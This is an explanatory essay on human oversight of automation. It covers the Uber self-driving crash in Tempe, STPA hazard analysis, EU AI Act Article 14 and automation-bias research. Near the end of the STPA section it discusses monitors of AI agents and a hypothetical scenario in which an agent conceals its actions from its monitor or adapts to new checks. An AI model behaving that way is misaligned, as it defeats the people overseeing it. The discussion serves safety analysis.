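*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI may add little independent information. It recommends deciding when the human and the AI should each reach a judgement before seeing the other's. Once a person has read the AI's answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, as with agreement between the two dials in the cockpit.

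These results don't show that people should leave every task to the stronger partner. The analyses exclude tasks that neither partner can do alone, and they measure average performance on whatever the experimenters chose to score, such as accuracy. A human reviewer who slightly lowers that average could still be worth having to prevent a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the relevant comparison is with humans alone when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when an AI's values differ from people's. But the results undermine the assumption that giving a person the final say makes decisions more accurate.

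### More than one human and one machine

Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, object that most models of human-machine teams assume one person, one machine and one well-defined task. During a wildfire or a military operation, several teams work with many machines on connected tasks, and the goals change along the way. In one study of military transport, the schedules a program proposed were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. Planners got more from the program once they could adjust its settings and add options of their own.

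People in such settings also reorganise themselves. Field researchers found that crews on US Navy aircraft carriers shift from a strict hierarchy to a flat, informal arrangement when conditions demand it, without anybody planning the change. A designer who fixes in advance who supervises which machine may hinder this. Naikar and colleagues want designers to start from the limits that everyone must respect, such as available resources and the organisation's values, and leave people and machines free to divide the work within those limits.

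Their objection is strongest against the ten levels of automation and the experiments based on them. It applies less to the ten challenges, whose examples include a brigade commander and staff. Coactive design also allows for extra team members, but its analysis grows quickly as they are added. If any member may perform a step and any other may help, each step requires two judgements about support in a team of two and 90 in a team of ten. Naikar and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids so many judgements, but they illustrate it with a hypothetical ambulance service and don't test it.

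## A fatal test drive in Tempe: supervision that could not work

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle driving itself along a test route in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to develop an automated driving system, and one person supervised it from the driver's seat. Naikar and colleagues had worried about wildfires and military operations, which involve many teams and shifting goals. In Tempe, human-machine cooperation failed even though the job involved only one human, one machine and one clear task.

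The arrangement was supervisory control. Sheridan, one of the two engineers who devised the ten levels of automation, divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. At Uber, managers and engineers did the planning and teaching. The operator was responsible for monitoring the car, intervening, and noting unusual events on a tablet.

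### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had data from the car and a video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
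| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; the software now classifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
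| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; withholds braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors worked throughout, but the software mispredicted Herzberg's path. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and on a typical goal for that kind of object, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's past positions. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had tracked them continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. It detected her more than four seconds before it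 predicted that she would be in the car's way.

The software also waited one second before acting if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking too abruptly. Uber's engineers wanted to prevent violent stops for dangers that did not exist. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the danger or look for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

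This rule, though shocking, probably did less harm than the software's delay in recognising the danger. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its normal limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

### What the company had decided

Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behavior on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording simpler and the company wanted to run more cars. The sole operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody sat in the next seat to notice a danger or see the operator looking at a phone.

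The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving the car. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the car's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre repeated the situation with a real car and a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

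Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash. The company had no safety department, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

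Regulators added little oversight. Federal guidance for testing automated cars was voluntary, and Arizona did not ask companies for an application if a person sat in the car.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described this kind of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People at every level of an organisation look for ways to save money and effort. Each change seems sensible to whoever makes it, but together the changes move the work towards the limit of safety, and nobody can see exactly where that limit is. In Tempe, the engineers who suppressed braking and those who switched off Volvo's system all relied on the operator. Managers then made the operator's job harder by removing the second person.

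### What the operator was doing

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, according to the NTSB. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

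Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it. According to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. The camera could not see the phone, so the video does not settle what she was looking at, but on either account she was not watching the road.

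The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car was leaving a curve when its radar first detected her, and even an attentive driver might not have seen her then. But she would have been in plain view on the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

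Visual Expert, a website on human factors and accidents, objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how supervising a self-driving car degrades human performance. The two are compatible if a "cause" is anything whose absence would have changed the outcome that night. But the analysis raises the separate question of whether Uber could reasonably expect its operators to stay attentive.

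### The ironies of automation

Psychologists had been warning about this job for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London explained why automating an industrial process may worsen the problems of the person in charge of it. Designers who think people are unreliable try to remove people from the process, but leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Uber's software could not anticipate a pedestrian who crossed in the middle of a block, so the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for such people.

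Operators in automated plants have to check that the automation is working and take over if it isn't. Bainbridge argued that people cannot do the checking when very little happens. The evidence came from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, in which people watched a display for rare signals. Even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving, and recommended one every two and a half hours.

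Taking over is also difficult because a person controlling a process needs to have in mind its current state and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Later researchers called it situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as noticing what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. Vasquez looked up with about one second left, which was hardly enough time to notice Herzberg, let alone work out where she was going.

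Skills also fade without practice, so someone who has been supervising automation may be least capable when they need to intervene. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which illustrates this better than Tempe does. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. The standard way to recover from a stall is to lower the nose, but one of them kept raising it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. The cockpit's design also contributed, because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

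Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The NTSB also cites research, in settings from air traffic control to simulated industrial plants, which found that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused the company of complacency too, because it had removed the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

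The ironies don't explain everything Vasquez did. Mackworth's volunteers were trying to pay attention, whereas she set up a distraction before she left the garage. Her 26.5-second glance came only about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads, too early for half an hour of monotony to explain it. She also knew the rule. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a profile of Vasquez, the cars left the garage past a poster that said "It Can Wait" and showed a driver staring at a phone.

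About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had control of the car three seconds later, which suggests that she could still take over when alerted. Before the crash, the alert came with only 0.2 seconds left. An alert at 1.2 seconds, when the software first detected the emergency, would also have been too late for a three-second response. To help, the software would have had to alert her earlier, while it was repeatedly reclassifying the object ahead. Such alerts might have been so frequent that operators learned to ignore them, a problem that has returned with coding agents that constantly ask for approval.

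Supervision could have worked that night, but Uber could not rely on it. The company had 40 cars and 254 operators in Tempe, and its safety plan required every operator to pay attention for almost every second of a shift. Bainbridge had already proposed a better rule, that a process whose failures develop within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Volvo had supplied an imperfect automatic response that was probably good enough to save Herzberg's life.

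### Who took the blame

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She also advised the police to have an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen, because the collision video probably misrepresented the driver's view.

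The case then went back to Maricopa County. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

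Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, calls the human in such a position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over what it did. After the accident at Three Mile Island, for instance, newspapers emphasised operator error, although the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level and managers had put off dealing with a filter that kept clogging.

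Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident becomes news at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

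The Tempe crash met both conditions. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. In the dashboard video, Herzberg seemed to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact. But when police later drove the same car slowly towards an officer with a bicycle, under the same lighting, the driver saw the officer from 637 feet away.

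The concept fits the criminal case well. Vasquez had no say in the braking rule, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to send her out alone, yet she was the only one convicted. It fits the rest of the story less well. The NTSB described Uber's decisions in detail, and nobody who reads its report would think the technology faultless. Vasquez also controlled where she was looking, which mattered most in those last seconds. The courts held her responsible for something she had done, so any unfairness lay in holding nobody else responsible.

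### Looking for the accident in advance

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Rasmussen's ideas into a method that designers can use before an accident happens. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, operators and software all act as controllers, each with a "process model" of what they control. An accident can happen without any part breaking if a controller acts on a wrong model. Uber's software, for example, worked as designed and reported no faults during the trip.

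The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018): define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. Applying STPA to Tempe is easier after the crash, because we know what went wrong, but the case shows how the steps work.

A loss is anything the people involved want to avoid. Here the main one is death or injury to anyone in or near the car. Others are damage to property and the end of the test programme. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. "A pedestrian crosses the road" is therefore not a hazard in Leveson's sense, because Uber could not control pedestrians. Two that Uber could control are:

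- The car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects.
- The car drives itself in conditions that its software and operator cannot handle.

The control structure shows who controls what and what information each controller receives in return. Commands pass down from the regulators to the car, and information should pass back up.

| Controller | What it could do | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
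| Federal road safety regulator | Publish voluntary guidance for companies | Voluntary safety reports; Uber submitted one more than seven months after the crash |
| State of Arizona | Allow or suspend testing | Very little, since it required no application |
| Uber's managers | Set staffing, training, rules and software design | Operators' notes; video that supervisors rarely watched |
| Operator | Brake, steer or switch off the software | The view of the road; the route on the tablet; sound alerts |
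| Driving software | Brake, steer and accelerate | Data from lidar, radar and cameras |

Even without the later steps, we can see that the operator could not tell that the software's classification of what it had detected was uncertain, and that the managers did not know where the operator was looking.

Next, the analyst asks whether it would be hazardous not to take each control action, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

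| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The software does not brake while a pedestrian is moving into the car's path |
| Provided | The software brakes hard for an object that isn't there while another car is close behind |
| Wrong time or order | The operator steers or brakes too late to avoid the pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software keeps withholding the brakes after the danger has become clear |

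The unsafe action in the second row did not happen in Tempe, but Uber's engineers withheld the brakes to prevent it, and so created another unsafe action. Listing both in the same table makes it harder to fix one without noticing the other.

In the last step, the analyst writes a causal scenario for each unsafe action. One scenario for the operator who brakes too late might begin with her trusting the car to deal with whatever is ahead, because it has done so on dozens of trips. She looks down. The software changes its classification of an object in the road several times, but the tablet shows only the route, and no alarm sounds. The passenger seat is empty, so no one else notices the object or her lowered eyes. Her supervisors assume that she is watching the road because no one has told them otherwise. When she looks up, she has too little time to understand what she sees and brake.

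Every sentence in the scenario suggests a requirement. For example, an alarm should sound within a few seconds if the operator looks away, and supervisors should find out about it. Uber introduced almost exactly this after the crash. It also brought back the second person, stopped withholding the brakes and kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. It was able to leave Volvo's emergency braking on by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber resumed testing with these changes within about nine months, so the obstacles that had justified the old design were not very hard to remove.

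### Applications to machine learning and frontier AI

Leveson and Thomas write that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same causes of accidents and many more, often ones in which software did what its designers had specified. Older methods such as failure mode and effects analysis start from the ways a part or a step can fail, so they are less suited to a case like Tempe, where the sensors, brakes and software all worked to specification. However, the comparison comes from STPA's own developers, and a longer list of scenarios is not necessarily more useful.

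Researchers have adapted STPA for machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules its designers wrote. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers on the subject and found that existing versions left out data collection and model training. Their version adds these steps to the control structure, and they tried it on an automatic emergency brake. An analyst can then trace a missed pedestrian to training data with too few people crossing between junctions, for instance, a cause that an analysis of the finished car could easily overlook.

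In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to text-to-image systems. They looked at how developers prepare the data, how the image model works with other models and how people use the product. Many of the problems they found, including social and ethical ones, arose between models, between teams, or between the product and its users. Testing only the image model would have missed these. The study is better evidence for analysing the whole system than for STPA in particular, because failure mode and effects analysis, the older method, found such problems too.

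The same group interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023). The interviewees thought the two methods could give structure to risk assessments that were often inconsistent, but doubted that such slow work would fit an industry that releases products so quickly.

The companies that build the most capable AI models rely heavily on capability thresholds, which means they test whether a model can do something dangerous and add protections if it can. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) argued that these companies had not described any structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and worked out how some of them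 could happen, finding causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. The paper recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and tests, and suggests that language models could do part of the analysis.

Suppose that a monitoring program flags suspicious actions by the agent and an employee can shut it down. A capability test measures what the agent could do, and a test of the monitor measures how many bad actions it flags. An analyst using STPA also asks whether the employee could act too late, perhaps because the flags arrive in a batch at the end of the day, or because a manager has tripled the number of agents one person watches. Decisions like these mattered in Tempe. Mylius's study is an exercise on a hypothetical deployment, so it can't show that a company using STPA would have fewer accidents.

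The method has limits that matter particularly for AI. It does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so a company with 200 scenarios needs another way to decide which to address first. Its results also depend on the control structure, and an analyst who leaves out the person in the passenger seat will not notice when that person is no longer there. The idea of a process model is also harder to apply to a large neural network. Engineers could look up the rule by which Uber's software discarded Herzberg's past positions, but nobody can yet look up most of what a language model has learned.

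STPA allows for false feedback, such as a faulty sensor or a misleading display, so an analyst can write a scenario in which an AI agent conceals its actions from its monitor. Unlike a faulty sensor, however, a capable agent might adapt when engineers add a second check. The analyst can list the places where deception would defeat the controls, but needs other evidence to judge whether the agent would attempt it.

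## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: cooperation written into law

Companies in the European Union will have less freedom to decide how to supervise their AI systems than Uber had with its cars in Tempe, where the choice was largely its own. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software used in hiring, education, policing and border control, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 lists what the people overseeing these systems must be able to do, though critics doubt that people can meet these requirements.

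### What the law asks, and of whom

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them and so prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

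- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. The table applies both articles to a hospital that buys an AI tool to find bleeding in brain scans.

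| Who | Duty | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out | The manufacturer shows doctors how certain the tool is and lets them reject a finding |
| Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The hospital chooses and trains the doctors, and backs them when they overrule the tool |
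| Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report it if it may present a risk | The hospital stops using the tool if it begins to miss bleeds, and tells the manufacturer and the regulator |

The deployer is still free to organise its own staff and resources, so the hospital decides how many scans each doctor checks in an hour, much as the pharmacy manager decided how many prescriptions each pharmacist approved.

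Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

### Nobody has to comply yet

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A program that screens job applications will therefore have to meet Article 14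 eight months before a brain-scan tool that counts as a medical device.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The amendment gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act.

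These standards matter because Article 14 is so general, and a harmonised standard gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Under these measures, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

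CEN-CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard on human oversight was further behind. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft in August in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October, which left little time to finish the standard by the end of the year. In late November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

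### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that a person keeps discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do what any of these three approaches requires of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms.

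A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can hire someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. The AI Act closes this loophole. A system used for a high-risk purpose remains high-risk even if a human is involved, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

Green counted the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act among the policies that demand meaningful involvement. These policies typically expect reviewers to be able to overrule the algorithm, to understand how it works and not to depend on it. The final Article 14 includes versions of all three requirements. Green argues that judges and police officers can usually overrule algorithms already, and that this hasn't helped much. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed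 in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The second flaw follows from the first. If a safeguard doesn't work but everyone believes it does, an agency can adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green gives the example of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which acknowledged that a program for predicting reoffending was imperfect but let judges consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their discretion. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the reviewer shields the agency's decision to buy the algorithm from blame, as well as the manufacturer.

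The legitimising effect should be weaker under the AI Act than in Wisconsin. Providers must also meet requirements on matters such as data and accuracy, and Article 14 presents oversight mainly as a remedy for the risks that remain. A provider could still leave a larger risk in place because a human will be watching, as Uber's engineers did.

Green would still allow human review, but within an alternative called institutional oversight. An agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm before getting approval. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but doesn't say that anyone must test it on people.

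### Do overseers catch errors and bias?

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events it failed to point out, which psychologists call errors of omission. They also followed its wrong recommendations when perfectly reliable instruments contradicted them, which are called errors of commission.

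More recent experiments have used professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Scans graded correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
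|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. By a rough calculation from these figures, their checking added little. They would have graded about 28 or 29 of the last 40 scans correctly, and someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 right. The inexperienced group would have got only about 25. A commercial tool should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, which would improve the total but might make each error harder to spot.

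Bias is harder to see than a wrong grade because it may not show in any single case. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany advice from either a fair AI system or one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

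That last finding suggests that failing to notice discrimination was only part of the problem. An overseer who does notice it may have no reason to act, or may not know whether the employer would approve.

Field evidence on whether people catch a system's errors is mixed. Green reports that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Lawmakers can exempt police forces from the two-person rule. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a program that scores reports of neglect. The staff probably did better because they had other information about the family, whereas a police officer comparing two faces has little besides the images.

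### Four conditions for effective oversight

Supporters of oversight rely on evidence like the Allegheny case. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept much of Green's criticism but consider the overall evidence mixed. They point to operators who caught errors and to designs that help. In one design, the machine offers a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this makes the pair more accurate than when the person can choose any answer.

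Sterz and colleagues therefore ask under what conditions oversight reduces risk. They propose four, which the table illustrates with the Tempe crash.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would make a real difference | Met: the brakes and steering wheel worked |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the possible actions | Partly met: the operator could see the road but not the software's uncertainty |
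| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Weak: the job was monotonous and she worked alone |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Doubtful: she spent a third of the drive looking down |

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a reviewer whose objections the organisation ignores. Self-control depends on the task as well as the person's character. They argue that oversight is ineffective if supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. On this view, Bainbridge's observation about monitoring is a reason to conclude that the requirement hasn't been met.

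Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they could influence it, knew enough about it and acted freely. These are the first three conditions, so Sterz and colleagues conclude that an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. An organisation that deprives its overseers of knowledge or control therefore makes them less useful and less blameworthy. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) modestly supports this connection. People who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash.

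The four conditions only partly answer Green. They explain why oversight fails in many of Green's cases. The judges, for instance, had causal power but may have lacked the knowledge to tell good recommendations from bad ones. However, the conditions do not show that ordinary workplaces can meet them at a reasonable cost. The definition is also somewhat circular, because overseers have enough knowledge if they know enough to achieve their aims, and an inspector may only find out after an accident that they knew too little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes the same difficulty in the law, which sets no threshold for effective oversight or for sufficient awareness of automation bias.

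### Who watches the brain-scan tool

Sterz and colleagues focus on the individual overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) extend this work to the organisation in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across an organisation, and judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe.

The framework has a task layer, which contains the work itself, and an oversight layer, which contains whatever the organisation has set up to watch over that work. Each layer can include people, technology and the organisation's rules. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the framework with a tool that looks for acute bleeding in head scans.

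| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect bleeding and make a diagnosis | Correct diagnostic errors and problems in the workflow |
| Technology | The AI tool, which marks suspect areas and gives a probability of bleeding | Software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes |
| People | Radiologists or emergency doctors who interpret the scans | A senior radiologist who audits decisions; safety officers who watch for declining accuracy |
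| Organisation | Clinical protocols and hospital IT | Time set aside for review; channels between front-line and senior staff |

These are roles, so one person can hold several. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help belongs to the task layer but joins the oversight layer when correcting the tool's mistake.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further by what the overseers can change. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds. In real-time oversight, a radiologist notices a missed bleed and corrects the report, which helps that patient. In systemic oversight, a safety officer sees in several weeks of data that such misses are increasing. The hospital then limits the tool to certain patients or suspends it, and the manufacturer may retrain it. In compliance oversight, an officer who enforces legal and contractual obligations can demand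 that the manufacturer retrain it. The radiologist's correction reaches the safety officer only if the hospital has given radiologists a way to pass it on.

This division helps with the problem shown in the bias experiment. A bank employee who sees one loan application at a time has little chance of noticing that a system disadvantages women, but someone who compares a thousand decisions can find the pattern easily. Giving that job to systemic overseers makes more sense than urging the employee to be vigilant.

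Oversight can also have more or less demanding aims:

- Handover requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, for example when a patient has moved and the scan is blurred.
- Error detection requires a person to notice that an apparently normal output is wrong, and to decide whether to override it.
- Synergy requires people to override the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, until the two together perform better than either alone.

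Much of the dispute over whether oversight works comes from mixing these aims. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for synergy in their meta-analyses and usually didn't find it. Article 14 calls for reduced risk rather than synergy, and the hospital could reduce risk through handover and error detection even if its doctors sometimes overruled the tool wrongly. But wrongly overruling the tool also counts as harm, so the hospital would need to measure both effects.

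To apply the framework, an organisation fills in a template that describes each layer and how its overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried this for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise was useful in the hiring case, where they found that two people with formal responsibility for oversight might each leave it to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template have fewer errors, so it is too early to say that the framework makes oversight effective by their own definition.

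The word "deliberate" in the definition can also exclude checks that nobody assigned. Gaube and colleagues have good reason to want organisations to assign oversight explicitly, but the pharmacy technicians who queried strange doses had no such assignment. A manager who filled in the template from job descriptions would miss their check, just as the robot's designers did. The template would work better if somebody first watched the staff at work, as Hutchins did in the cockpit.

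*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding overseers also creates new targets for attackers, who can bribe or threaten the overseers or tamper with the information they receive.

### How sociotechnical is the law?

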